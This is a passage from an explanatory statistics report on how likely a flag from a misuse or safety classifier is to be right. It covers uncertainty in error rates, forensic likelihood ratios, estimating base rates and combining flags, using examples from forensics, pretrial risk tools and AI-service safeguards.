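to the average LR, as long as *f* is far below 1 in 20,000. Rates between one in ten million and one in a million add 37,000. Rates between one in a hundred million and one in ten million add another 37,000, and so on without end. One false positive in the test is enough to make the average finite, but it is then 16,000, twice the correct 8,000.

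### Adding the uncertainty in the true-positive rate

The 80% TPR is also an estimate. Suppose the engineers measured it on 100 malicious accounts and the classifier flagged 80. With a uniform prior, the mean TPR is 81/102, or 79.4%, and the LR falls only from 16,000 to 15,900. A 95% interval for the TPR runs from about 71% to 87%. Combining the lower limit with the rule-of-three limit on the FPR gives an LR of at least 4,740 and a PPV of at least 4.5%. The PPV would be that low only if both rates were near their worst plausible values.

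The FPR causes far more uncertainty. With the TPR held at 80%, the uniform prior gives a 95% interval for the LR of about 4,300 to 630,000, so the PPV could be anywhere from 4% to 86%. With the Jeffreys prior, the interval for the LR runs from about 6,400 to 33 million. The lower ends are similar because a much higher FPR would probably have produced a false positive in the test. The upper ends differ by a factor of about 50 because a test of 20,000 accounts with no false positives can't distinguish an FPR of one in a million from one in a billion, so the upper end depends heavily on the prior.

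### Forensic evidence with too little data

Forensic scientists face the same problem when a DNA type from a crime scene is missing from their database. Vergeer (2026), in *From specific-source feature-based to common-source score-based likelihood-ratio systems*, notes that a match has an LR of 1 / γ, where γ is the type's known frequency in the population. Using the observed frequency of zero would give every match with a new type an infinite LR.

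Slooten and Berger (2017), in *Response paper to "The likelihood of encapsulating all uncertainty"*, give a formula for any characteristic that a suspect shares with a trace. If *m* people in the database have the characteristic and *n* don't, a uniform prior gives

LR = (*m* + *n* + 3) / (*m* + 2).

A DNA match has a likelihood ratio (LR) of about 10,000 when nobody in a database of 20,000 has the matching type. A flag that caught every malicious account, and had no false positives in a test of 20,000 benign ones, would have an LR of about 20,000. The DNA figure is lower because the trace is itself an observation of the type. If the suspect didn't leave the trace, somebody else with that type did.

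Other fields compare evidence that varies continuously, such as voices. In *Avoiding overstating the strength of forensic evidence*, Morrison and Poh describe a case in which the question was whether a voice on a telephone recording belonged to the elder or the younger of two sisters. The experts had five known recordings of each sister and reduced each recording to a single number. The two sisters' numbers didn't overlap. The usual method, linear discriminant analysis, fits two bell curves of equal width to the numbers and divides the height of one curve by the height of the other. A bell curve's height far from its center depends heavily on its estimated width, and ten recordings are too few to estimate that width well.

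Morrison and Poh compared this method with three that pull the LR toward 1, which statisticians call *shrinkage*:

- The Bayesian method allows for uncertainty in the center and width of each curve by using wide priors. This gives the curves thicker tails, so the ratio between them is less extreme.
- Empirical lower and upper bounds leave moderate LRs alone and cap extreme ones. The cap is the value at which one additional misleading result would make decisions worse than ignoring the evidence entirely.
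- Regularized logistic regression fits a formula that turns a score into odds. When two groups don't overlap, the best-fitting formula is infinitely steep, so the method adds invented data points that count equally for both groups. Morrison and Poh gave these the weight of five real points.

For the disputed recording, the LRs in favor of the younger sister were as follows.

| Method | LR |
|---|---|
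| Linear discriminant analysis | about 1,700,000,000,000,000,000 |
| Bayesian, wide priors | 2,439 |
| Empirical bounds | 5 |
| Regularized logistic regression | 4.6 |

All four methods favor the same sister. An LR of more than a billion billion from ten known recordings is absurd, and Morrison and Poh think even the Bayesian figure may be hard to justify. The empirical bound of 5 is just the number of recordings of each sister.

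The same kind of bound applies to a flag. Suppose acting on a flag is worthwhile only if its LR is at least *L*. Acting then does more good than harm if the TPR is greater than *L* × FPR. Adding one imaginary false positive to the clean test makes the FPR 1 in 20,000. With a TPR of 0.8, acting is therefore worthwhile only if *L* is below 0.8 × 20,000 = 16,000, which is also the LR with a uniform prior.

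Morrison and Poh measured the downside of shrinkage with the *log likelihood ratio cost*. van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues (2024), in *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science*, explain that a perfect method scores 0 and a method that always reports an LR of 1 scores 1. For each case in which the hypothesis is false, the method incurs a penalty of log₂(1 + LR), so a misleading LR brings a larger penalty the further it is above 1. A method that reported an infinite LR for even one innocent person would have an infinite score.

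| Data | Linear discriminant | Bayesian | Empirical bounds | Regularized regression | Ordinary regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voices, system 1 | 0.410 | 0.413 | 0.412 | 0.430 | 0.413 |
| Voices, system 2 | 0.357 | 0.374 | 0.361 | 0.290 | 0.261 |
| Faces, system 1 | 0.220 | 0.215 | 0.206 | 0.181 | 0.169 |
| Faces, system 2 | 0.167 | 0.159 | 0.143 | 0.115 | 0.104 |
| Glass fragments | 0.391 | 0.413 | 0.389 | 0.104 | 0.021 |

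Ordinary logistic regression, without the invented data, performed better than the regularized version every time. These datasets were much larger than the one for the sisters, with over a hundred same-source comparisons and thousands of different-source ones, so there was less need for shrinkage. Morrison and Poh still prefer the regularized version in general because it gives defensible values when data are scarce and doesn't assume that scores follow bell curves of equal width. They also argue that the performance measure doesn't account for the special importance of not overstating evidence in court.

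In simulations whose scores followed such curves, the Bayesian method was the most accurate or close to it under every condition. But it still often overstated the evidence, while regularized regression almost never did. The weight of five invented points is arbitrary, and Morrison and Poh concede that it may have been too high. They did not rerun their experiments with a lower weight because they advise others to fix the weight before looking at the data.

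These methods are unnecessary when a study has recorded enough errors. Ypma (2024), in *Evidential strength of categorical expert witness statements*, calculated LRs from large studies in which examiners judged samples of known origin. In one, firearms examiners declared a match in 1,076 of 1,429 cases in which the gun had fired the bullet, and in 20 of 2,891 cases in which it hadn't. The LR is therefore 0.753 / 0.0069, or 109. If the decisions were independent, a 95% interval runs from about 70 to 180, far narrower than any interval from a test with no false positives.

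The highest LR Ypma found for a declared match was 376, for fingerprints, although experts and the public both expect such a match to have an LR above 100,000. Part of the gap may exist because several studies deliberately used pairs that were difficult to tell apart. If a study contained only the hardest 1% of comparisons, and examiners never made mistakes on the other 99%, the LR in ordinary work would be 100 times higher.

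### Whether a likelihood ratio should have an interval

Forensic statisticians disagree about whether an expert who reports an LR should also report its uncertainty. Lund and Iyer (2017), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, say this is essential. In Bayesian theory, jurors multiply their own prior odds by their own LR. Lund and Iyer object to having jurors use the expert's LR instead, because an LR depends on personal choices, such as the statistical model and the weight given to each innocent explanation. Even professional statisticians can't show that one set of choices is correct.

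They want experts to show the range of LRs that reasonable models produce. Their *lattice of assumptions* orders sets of assumptions by strength. The range narrows as the assumptions get stronger, which gives an *uncertainty pyramid*. For the clean test, the weakest assumption might be that the 20,000 accounts are independent and typical of the service. The rule of three then gives only a lower bound of 5,333 for the LR. Adding a beta prior with *a* = *b* somewhere between 0.5 and 1 narrows the LR to between 16,000 and 32,000, and choosing the uniform prior gives 16,000. Without the assumption that the test was typical, the range extends lower, because the service may have sources of error that the test didn't, such as stolen accounts.

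Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *A response to "Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence"*, call this a straw man. They say nobody recommends that jurors adopt an expert's LR without question. Experts explain their assumptions and face cross-examination, and the jury can accept, reject or modify the figure. They also consider it good practice to check how the LR changes under different assumptions, and say forensic scientists already do so. But they deny that an LR has a true value that an expert could get wrong, because an LR describes what somebody knows.

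Slooten and Berger, who also hold this view, argue that an LR already includes uncertainty about how common a characteristic is. A small database brings the LR closer to 1, so attaching an interval as well would misrepresent what the interval means. In their example, the unknown culprit in an American city spells "colour" the British way, and so does the suspect. One expert has a sample of 497 people, of whom 3 use that spelling. Another has data on 9,997 people, of whom 98 are from the UK, and assumes that everyone from the UK uses that spelling and nobody else does. Slooten and Berger's formula gives an LR of 100 for both experts.

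The two LRs would respond differently to new data. If between zero and four of the next 100 people wrote "colour", the first expert's LR would end up between 120 and 67, and the second's between 101 and 97. Slooten and Berger agree that a court may want to know this, especially when deciding whether to wait for more data. But they say it doesn't change how far the present evidence should move anyone's odds.

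Morrison and Poh mention a possible compromise in which both camps use methods with shrinkage without agreeing on what probability means. That disagreement matters less for flags. A classifier has a real FPR on a given population, which engineers could measure more precisely by testing more accounts, so an interval for that rate makes sense even if the LR has no true value. Updating the odds of malice still requires a single LR, and the ratio of the two mean rates provides it. The interval is more useful for deciding whether to run another test.

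With a uniform prior, a second test of 20,000 benign accounts has about an even chance of producing no false positives, which would double the LR to 32,000. One false positive would leave the LR at 16,000, and two would lower it to 10,700. The average LR over all possible results is about 22,000, in line with Slooten and Berger's proof that more data can be expected to raise the LR. A classifier that had wrongly flagged 99 of two million benign accounts would also have an LR of 16,000, but a second test of 20,000 would hardly change it.

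### An audit with no false positives

Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, reports a test of this kind from October 2026. He audited Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens messages for platforms with young users. Language models wrote the 2,332 test messages and conversations, which were in English, Ukrainian and mixtures of languages. The test covered six kinds of harm, and most of the harmless cases, such as a bank's genuine warning about fraud, resembled harmful ones. The vendor engaged a company for the audit, and that company commissioned and funded it, but Tuzhykov writes that the vendor had no editorial control.

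In three of the six categories, the service flagged none of the 115 to 118 harmless English cases. The point estimate of the PPV is then 100% at any base rate. Tuzhykov instead reported lower bounds on the PPV, which combine the lower 95% limit on the TPR with the upper 95% limit on the FPR. He used Wilson intervals, whose upper limit with no false positives in *n* harmless cases is 3.84 / (*n* + 3.84), or 3.2% for these categories. The table gives the results for English at a base rate of 1%.

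| Category | TPR | FPR | PPV from observed rates | Lower bound on PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment fraud | 84.9% | 0 | 100% | 19.5% |
| Romance scams | 85.5% | 0 | 100% | 20.0% |
| Gambling harm | 85.6% | 0 | 100% | 20.0% |
| Recruiting money mules | 94.1% | 1.7% | 36% | 12.8% |
| Bullying | 89.1% | 1.7% | 35% | 11.9% |
| Social engineering | 92.5% | 4.3% | 18% | 8.3% |

An FPR of 1.7% corresponds to two false positives, which lower the observed PPV from 100% to about 35% but the lower bound only from about 20% to 12%. Similarly, when Tuzhykov reran the same cases, the service flagged one harmless case about romance scams, which would reduce the observed PPV in that category from 100% to about 50%. With a uniform prior on the FPR, the PPV would already have been about 50% after the original run, which had no false positives in that category.

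The lower bounds don't predict the PPV on a real platform, which could be higher because ordinary messages are less likely than these look-alikes to cause false positives. But Tuzhykov warns that the intervals may be too narrow, because they assume independent cases and many of the invented cases were variations on others or came from the same batch. The service also did worse on a small set of messages from a language model that had written none of the others, catching 19 of 28 harmful messages and flagging 2 of 26 harmless ones.

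A flag in this audit also doesn't necessarily count against the sender. Tuzhykov classed a message as harmful if a moderator should see it, including messages from victims describing ongoing abuse and from bystanders reporting it. Across all languages, the service flagged 91.1% of harmful messages and 1.6% of harmless ones, which gives an LR of about 58 for harmful content. It flagged 774 of the 814 messages from perpetrators, but also 300 of the 365 from victims and bystanders. For the hypothesis that the sender is a perpetrator, those 300 flags also count as false positives, and the LR for this mix of messages is only 4.5.

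## Finding the base rate and the probability that a flag is right

Engineers need both a flag's likelihood ratio (LR) and the base rate to tell how often the flag is right. For a rare harm, the base rate is often harder to find because nobody has counted the malicious accounts. It is easier to start by asking how strong a flag would have to be at any given base rate.

### The likelihood ratio a flag needs

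Suppose a service wants at least a share α of its flags to be right. A PPV of α corresponds to posterior odds of α / (1 − α), and the prior odds are *p* / (1 − *p*). Posterior odds equal prior odds times LR, so the flag reaches the target only if

LR ≥ α / (1 − α) × (1 − *p*) / *p*.

| Base rate | LR for PPV of 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 | 9 | 81 | 891 |
| 1 in 100 | 11 | 99 | 891 | 9,801 |
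| 1 in 1,000 | 111 | 999 | 8,991 | 98,901 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,111 | 9,999 | 89,991 | 989,901 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 11,111 | 99,999 | 899,991 | 9,899,901 |

If malicious intent is ten times rarer, the flag's likelihood ratio must be about ten times higher to give the same probability that the flag is right. Raising the target probability from 50% to 90% multiplies the required likelihood ratio by 9, and raising it from 50% to 99% multiplies it by 99.

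A flag can meet the middle target of being right half the time only if the FPR is no higher than *p* / (1 − *p*), because the TPR is at most 100%. For a rare harm, this limit is approximately the base rate.

### Alarms for computer break-ins

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) did an early version of this calculation for intrusion detection, the automatic search of a computer's activity logs for signs of a break-in. He imagined a small site with a couple of dozen users, whose computers write 1,000,000 log entries a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting ten entries, so 20 entries in a million would involve an intrusion attempt, a base rate of 2 in 100,000.

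With an FPR of 1 in 100,000, a detector that caught every intrusion would have a PPV of about two thirds. (The paper also misprints this as 0.66%.) At a more realistic TPR of 70%, the PPV would be 58%. If the FPR rose to 1 in 1,000, the PPV would be 2% at best, and the site would have about 100 false alarms a day. Axelsson expected the person in charge of security to stop paying attention at that rate. He concluded that false alarms, not missed intrusions, limit how useful a detector can be. He doubted that existing methods could reach an FPR of 1 in 100,000 while catching at least half of the intrusions.

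Axelsson admitted that his probabilities were subjective. He thought one or two intrusions a day was a reasonable guess, and used two. With one intrusion a day, the PPV of the 70% detector would fall from 58% to 41%. It would fall just as far if the computers wrote twice as many log entries and the intrusions left no more traces than before. Axelsson expected something like this as computers got faster, which would lower the PPV even if detectors stayed equally good.

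### Predicting violence before trial

Courts in the United States use risk assessment tools on more than a million defendants a year, partly to help judges decide whom to jail before trial. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) applies the same bound to these tools. In most places, police re-arrest 2% to 5% of released defendants for a violent felony before trial. At a 3% re-arrest rate, a "high risk" flag needs an LR of at least 32 to be right half the time, but Pollanen estimates that existing tools have LRs between about 2 and 6.

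Pollanen's main example is COMPAS, a risk assessment tool with public data on 4,743 people in Broward County, Florida. It flagged 39.6% of those later arrested for violence and 9.2% of the others, which gives an LR of 4.3 (95% interval 3.1 to 5.8). The base rate in these data was 17.3%, and the PPV was 47%. Pollanen then kept the LR the same and lowered the base rate.

| Base rate | PPV at an LR of 4.3 | Flagged people per correct flag |
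|---|---|---|
| 17.3% | 47% | 2.1 |
| 5% | 18% | 5.5 |
| 3% | 12% | 8.5 |
| 2% | 8% | 12.5 |

Pollanen calls the last column the *number needed to detain*, because a court that jailed everyone flagged would hold that many people for each violent offense it prevented.

The projection is uncertain because violence was defined more broadly in the Florida data than in the 2% to 5% figures, and a tool's LR for one outcome may not hold for another. But the conclusion would hold even if the error were large. If COMPAS's LR were twice as high for the more serious violence, its PPV at a base rate of 3% would still be only 21%.

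Developers often respond to disappointing predictions by *recalibrating*, which means rescaling a tool's scores so that the stated probabilities match what happens. Recalibration that keeps people in the same order can't raise the LR, because the tool still flags the same people at the corresponding new threshold, so the TPR and the FPR stay the same. It can still be worthwhile, since a judge learns more from "12%" than from "high risk". Raising the threshold can increase the LR, but the tool then misses more people. Pollanen judges that for the Public Safety Assessment, another widely used tool, a threshold high enough for a PPV above 50% at a 3% base rate would miss most of the people who go on to commit violence.

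He also built a simple model of how policing affects these tools. The tool counts ten yes-or-no markers, such as earlier arrests, and flags people who have enough of them. The model compares two groups. In both, 3% of people will be violent, and each of those people has a 68% chance of having any given marker. The groups differ only in how often people who will not be violent have picked up markers through police attention.

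| | Lightly policed | Heavily policed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of each marker if not violent | 15% | 35% |
| TPR | 62.4% | 62.4% |
| FPR | 1.1% | 14.8% |
| LR | 56.7 | 4.2 |
| PPV | 64% | 11% |

The markers are 2.3 times as common among nonviolent people in the heavily policed group, but the FPR is 13 times as high because a person needs several markers at once to be flagged. The pattern is similar but milder in the Florida data, where Black defendants had 1.8 times as many risk factors on average as white defendants, and an FPR 2.9 times as high. Pollanen doesn't claim that these data show policing is the cause.

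The model assumes that heavier policing adds no markers to violent people. When he let it add some, the gap between the two LRs narrowed only from about 13-fold to 12-fold. Other limitations are harder to check. Real tools may weigh and combine markers in more complicated ways, the evidence comes from one county, and re-arrest partly measures where police are looking. A misuse classifier that counted earlier complaints could have the same weakness with innocent users who attract complaints.

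### Borrowing a base rate

The simplest of three ways to find a base rate is to take it from published statistics, as Pollanen did. The statistic has to measure the same harm that the classifier predicts. Between 20% and 30% of released defendants are re-arrested for some offense, but using 25% as the base rate for violent re-arrest would give a PPV of 59% for COMPAS instead of 12%. The statistic also has to come from a similar population. Pollanen notes that the violent re-arrest rate in New York City is often below 2%.

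Operators of AI services have few outside figures to borrow. OpenAI has published estimates for mental health emergencies, which are at least comparable to malicious use in rarity. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change such numbers significantly, and that its estimates may change materially. It also has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of these conversations, and the post doesn't explain whether the percentages allow for them. Another chatbot company that used the 0.07% figure would inherit these uncertainties and would also be assuming that its users resemble ChatGPT's.

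### Correcting the flag rate for errors

The second way uses the service's own logs. The flag rate includes false flags and leaves out the malicious cases that the classifier missed, but if the error rates are known, both can be corrected. The flag rate is

flag rate = *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR,

and solving for *p* gives

*p* = (flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

The numerator removes the false flags, and the denominator scales up the rest to allow for missed cases. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), and epidemiologists call it the *Rogan-Gladen estimator*.

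The correction works well when the harm is common. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) looked for security weaknesses in skills, which are packages of instructions and code that people add to AI agents. A classifier flagged 26.1% of the skills. In a set of 200 that the researchers had checked, it caught 52 of the 63 vulnerable skills and wrongly flagged 8 of the other 137. The corrected estimate of the share of skills that are vulnerable is 26.5%. If the true FPR were 5% higher than measured (6.1% instead of 5.8%), the estimate would fall only to 26.2%.

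The same small error makes the estimate useless on the service with ten million accounts. On that service, 100 accounts are malicious, and the classifier, which has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 0.01%, flags 1,080 accounts. Here is what the engineers would conclude if they measured the FPR slightly wrong.

| FPR they use | Expected false flags | Estimated malicious accounts | Implied PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
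| 0.0095% | 950 | 163 | 12% |
| 0.0100% (correct) | 1,000 | 100 | 7.4% |
| 0.0105% | 1,050 | 38 | 2.8% |
| 0.0110% | 1,100 | −25 | below zero |

Overstating the FPR by 5% cuts the estimate by about 62%, and overstating it by 10% makes it negative. The engineers are subtracting two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in either one is large compared with the difference. A relative error in the FPR changes the estimate by that error times the ratio of false flags to true ones, so the estimator is least reliable where most flags are wrong. The ratio is 12.5 here, which turns a 5% error into a 62.5% error. In the study of agent skills, it was only about 0.2.

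More testing would not make the estimate reliable. Measuring an FPR to within 5% with 95% confidence takes about 1,540 false positives. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the engineers would need more than 15 million accounts known to be benign, and the service has only ten million accounts in total. Even if they knew the FPR exactly, the number of false flags would vary by chance, and the estimate could easily fall anywhere from 20 to 180 malicious accounts.

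This difficulty became a public controversy during the COVID-19 pandemic. In April 2020, researchers tested 3,330 volunteers in Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies, and 50 tests were positive. Two of those researchers and their colleagues later reanalyzed the data in *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (Cai, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2020). Their estimates, which don't adjust for how the volunteers differed from the county's population, depended heavily on the blood samples used to measure the FPR. With 371 samples assumed to be free of antibodies, of which 3 tested positive, the estimated prevalence was 0.85%, with a 95% interval from zero to 2.06%, so the data were compatible with every positive being false. With 3,324 such samples, of which 16 tested positive, the estimate was 1.24%, with an interval from 0.68% to 1.87%. Testing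 more volunteers could not have removed the uncertainty about the FPR.

Cai and colleagues add that most of the apparent false positives were probably real infections, because many of the comparison samples dated from the pandemic. Some apparent false positives in the malware data from the first section may likewise have been real malware, because the "benign" samples were unverified.

When the flag rate is below the assumed FPR, the estimate is negative, which *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) lists as one of the method's main limitations. Analysts often replace a negative estimate with zero. This reduces the error in some underestimates but leaves every overestimate unchanged, so the estimates become too high on average. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) found this effect in simulations where at most 5% of people had antibodies and the test's FPR was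 5% or more.

The formula also assumes that the error rates measured in a test hold for everything the classifier sees. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) states this assumption. The researchers had a language model judge whether pairs of review comments were similar, measured its errors on 164 pairs, and applied the correction to 65,704 pairs. The assumption is doubtful for a misuse classifier, because a few more professionals among the users could easily change the FPR by far more than 5%.

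When a classifier flags nothing, its TPR is needed to set an upper limit on the base rate. If a classifier that catches 20% of positive cases checks 10,000 cases and flags none, the rule of three puts the flag rate below 0.03%, so the base rate is below 0.15%. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language model that checked the work of AI agents handling customer transactions. It detected only about a fifth of the known types of failure and flagged nothing in one batch. The researchers did not know its TPR for individual cases, so they were right to conclude that they could not infer how common failures were from a flag rate near zero.

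### Auditing a random sample

The third way is to have people investigate a random sample of cases. Meta does this to estimate what share of views on Facebook and Instagram are of content that breaks its rules. Reviewers label the sampled views, and sometimes two people label the same one and a third settles disagreements. For very rare violations, reviewers find too few examples for a proper estimate, so Meta publishes only an upper limit, such as 0.04% of views.

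A plain random sample would do no better on the service with ten million accounts. A random sample of 10,000 accounts would have a 90% chance of containing no malicious ones, in which case the engineers could conclude only that the base rate is below 0.03%, which is 30 times the true figure. Reviewers' mistakes would also affect the estimate. If they wrongly judged one benign account in a thousand to be malicious, they would report about ten malicious accounts in the sample, making the estimated base rate about a hundred times too high. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announces that the company is starting to use AI to help measure violations, and any errors those tools make will affect the estimates too.

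Sampling flagged and unflagged accounts separately is much more efficient. Suppose reviewers investigate 200 of the 1,080 flagged accounts and find that 15 are malicious. The PPV is about 7.5%, with a 95% interval from 4.6% to 12%. Because the PPV is the share of flagged accounts that are malicious, the reviewers didn't need the base rate, the TPR or the FPR. They do need to judge the intent behind each account as well as its content.

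The audit also leads back to the base rate. Since PPV × flag rate is the share of all accounts that are both flagged and malicious,

*p* = PPV × flag rate / TPR.

With these figures, 81 accounts (7.5% of 1,080) are correctly flagged, and dividing 81 by the TPR of 80% gives about 101 malicious accounts in all. This formula doesn't use the FPR or subtract anything, so a 5% error in the TPR changes the answer by only about 5%. Cai and colleagues recommend the medical equivalent, giving everyone who tests positive a second, independent test.

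The TPR is now the weakest part of this estimate. If malicious users have found ways around the classifier and the TPR is really 40%, there are about 200 malicious accounts instead of 101. Sampling unflagged accounts can test this, but only roughly. If reviewers find no malicious accounts in a sample of 10,000, the classifier could still have missed as many as 3,000, which would put the TPR below 3%.

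*Stratified sampling* can narrow the range. Meta samples more heavily where violations are more likely, and a service could do the same with unflagged accounts that scored just below the threshold. An account that had a one in five chance of selection then counts as five in the estimate. This method finds malicious accounts that the classifier narrowly missed with few reviews, but it doesn't find careful criminals whose accounts look ordinary.

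### A ceiling from the flag rate

An outsider can't audit a company's flags. But if the company publishes its flag rate, there is a limit on how many of the flags can be right. The PPV is *p* × TPR / flag rate, and the TPR can't exceed 100%, so

PPV ≤ *p* / flag rate.

There can't be more correct flags than malicious cases. On the service with ten million accounts, 100 accounts are malicious and 1,080 are flagged, so at most 9.3% of the flags can be right. The actual figure is 7.4%. Calculating the maximum requires a base rate, or at least an upper limit on one, but not the FPR.

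Anthropic has published a flag rate for classifiers that protect its AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that screens for attempts to get dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe that uses little compute monitors every exchange between a user and the model. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and a weighted combination of the two scores determines whether the system flags the exchange. The researchers ran the system in *shadow deployment*, on real traffic but without acting on its output, from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. It flagged 0.05% of traffic, compared with 0.38% reported for an earlier system.

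If one exchange in 100,000 were malicious, at most 2% of these flags could be right. That base rate is an assumption, and the 2% ceiling changes in proportion to it.

| Assumed base rate | Highest possible PPV, 0.05% flagged | Highest possible PPV, 0.38% flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2% | 0.26% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20% | 2.6% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 100% | 13% |

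Cunningham and colleagues sometimes discuss the flag rate as if it were the false-positive rate, but they did not divide the flagged exchanges into true and false positives. The two rates are nearly the same if malice is rare enough. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the false-positive rate must be between 0.049% and 0.05%, and the likelihood ratio can't exceed about 2,040. But if one exchange in 2,000 were malicious, every flag might be correct, which would make the false-positive rate zero.

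A lower flag rate raises the maximum possible PPV, but the actual PPV may not rise, because a classifier can also flag less by missing more of what it should catch. Much of the drop from the earlier system's 0.38% may have had causes other than the new design, since Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the earlier design flagged only 0.073% of production traffic.

For a later model, Claude Fable 5, Anthropic estimated that a separate restriction, on help with developing advanced language models, would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026). At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, at most 3.3% of that restriction's flags could be right. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an update meant to reduce false positives among *fallbacks*, in which the system switches to a less capable model after a question about biology. In testing, the update removed about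 85% of fallbacks. If all of those were mistakes, at most 15% of the original fallbacks were right, whatever the base rate. But the update may also have removed some correct ones.

In these figures, whether a flag is right depends on the content, not on the user's intent. In a document on a newer model, Fable 5.1, Anthropic defines false positives as uses that the classifier is not intended to block, and says the classifiers will continue to block some benign or borderline uses out of caution. Under that definition, a flag on an innocent vaccine researcher may count as right.

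### Which cases to count

The 2% ceiling applies to exchanges, not to people. Suppose 100 of 10 million exchanges are malicious and the classifier flags 5,000. If it catches all 100, then 2% of the flagged exchanges are malicious. But if four people sent those 100, and 4,000 innocent people sent the other 4,900 flagged exchanges, only 0.1% of the flagged people are malicious.

The base rate must therefore use the same unit as the TPR and the FPR. OpenAI's estimated rate of signs of psychosis or mania is seven times as high per weekly user as per message. Meta counts views when it measures harmful posts, because a post that nobody sees does little harm. It counts monthly active users when it measures fake accounts.

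After choosing the unit, one must also choose the population, which statisticians call the *reference class*. In the murder cases, the answer depended on whether that population was all husbands or the husbands of murdered wives. The choice also matters for Pollanen, whose base rates come from defendants whom judges released. Judges presumably detain the more dangerous defendants, so the rate among all defendants is probably higher. Pollanen calls his analysis conservative for this reason, but a higher base rate would make the flags right more often than he calculates. A better defense of his analysis is that the difference is probably too small to matter. Doubling the base rate from 3% to 6% would lower the LR required for a PPV of 50% from 32 to about 16, which is still far above what the tools achieve.

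Suppose one million of the service's ten million accounts are new and the rest are long established, and 90 of the 100 malicious accounts are new. The classifier has the same error rates for new and long-established accounts.

| | Established | New | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 9,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Malicious | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| False flags | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
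| PPV | 0.9% | 42% | 7.4% |

All three percentages are correct for the accounts they describe, but someone who knows that a flagged account is new and still uses 7.4% is ignoring relevant information. In general, the best reference class is the narrowest one with decent estimates of both the base rate and the error rates. The error rates have to come from the same class as the base rate. If the classifier flagged benign new accounts at five times the rate in the table, it would produce 500 false flags among them, and the PPV for new accounts would fall from 42% to 13%.

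### When the base rate is a guess

Often none of these methods gives a precise base rate, and the sensible course is to calculate the PPV for a range of them.

| Base rate | LR of 100 | LR of 1,000 | LR of 8,000 | LR of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 9.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 7.4% | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.1% | 44% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.1% | 50% | 89% | 99% |
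| 1 in 100 | 50% | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |

If the plausible base rates run from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000, malice remains very improbable at all of them after a flag with an LR of 100. The account flag has an LR of 8,000, so its PPV could be anywhere from 0.8% to 44%, and the right response to a flagged account may depend on where in that range the PPV falls. If it does, a modest audit of flagged accounts is more useful than further argument about the base rate.

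Anyone who needs a single figure before the audit should average the possible base rates, not the possible PPVs. If 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 10,000 seem equally likely, the average base rate is about 1 in 20,000, and the account flag has a PPV of 29%. Averaging the two PPVs, 0.8% and 44%, would give 23%, which is too low because a flag on an account is some evidence for the higher base rate.

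## Combining several flags on one person

On the service with ten million accounts, an account flagged once has a 7.4% chance of being malicious. Suppose a second classifier flags it too. This classifier catches 90% of malicious accounts and wrongly flags 0.9% of benign ones, so its LR is 100. If the two classifiers' errors are unrelated, multiplying the odds after the first flag (80 to 1,000) by 100 gives 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. Of the accounts the first classifier flagged, the second also flags 72 of the 80 malicious ones and 9 of the 1,000 benign ones.

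The second flag alone would have raised the probability of malice only from 0.001% to 0.1%. It raises the probability much more here because the first flag had already ruled out nearly all the benign accounts.

### Weight of evidence

Alan Turing used this rule to break ciphers in the Second World War, sometimes with thousands of small clues. He added the logarithms of the ratios instead of multiplying the ratios, as he explains in a declassified wartime paper, *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (Turing, 2015). He called a factor of ten in the odds a *ban*, after the town of Banbury, and a tenth of a ban a *deciban*. I. J. Good, the statistician who answered Dershowitz, worked with Turing during the war. In *Weight of Evidence* (Good), he estimates that a deciban, which multiplies the odds by about 5/4, is about the smallest weight of evidence that people can perceive.

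Turing's example is a man who may have died of heart failure. One man in five dies of it, so the prior odds are 1 to 4, or −6 decibans. The man died in bed, which is more common with heart failure than with other causes and adds 4.3 decibans. His father's death from heart failure adds 3.8, and his ground-floor bedroom adds 10. The total is 12.1 decibans, or odds of about 16 to 1. (Turing remarks that his facts are "no doubt hopelessly inaccurate".)

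The same sum for the account looks like this.

| | Odds or LR | Decibans |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds | 1 to 99,999 | −50 |
| First flag | 8,000 | +39 |
| Second flag | 100 | +20 |
| Posterior odds | 8 to 1 | +9 |

The absence of a flag is also evidence. If the second classifier checks the account and doesn't flag it, the odds of malice fall to 8 to 991, and the probability drops from 7.4% to 0.8%. Counting only the flags and ignoring the classifiers that found nothing therefore overstates the case against the account holder.

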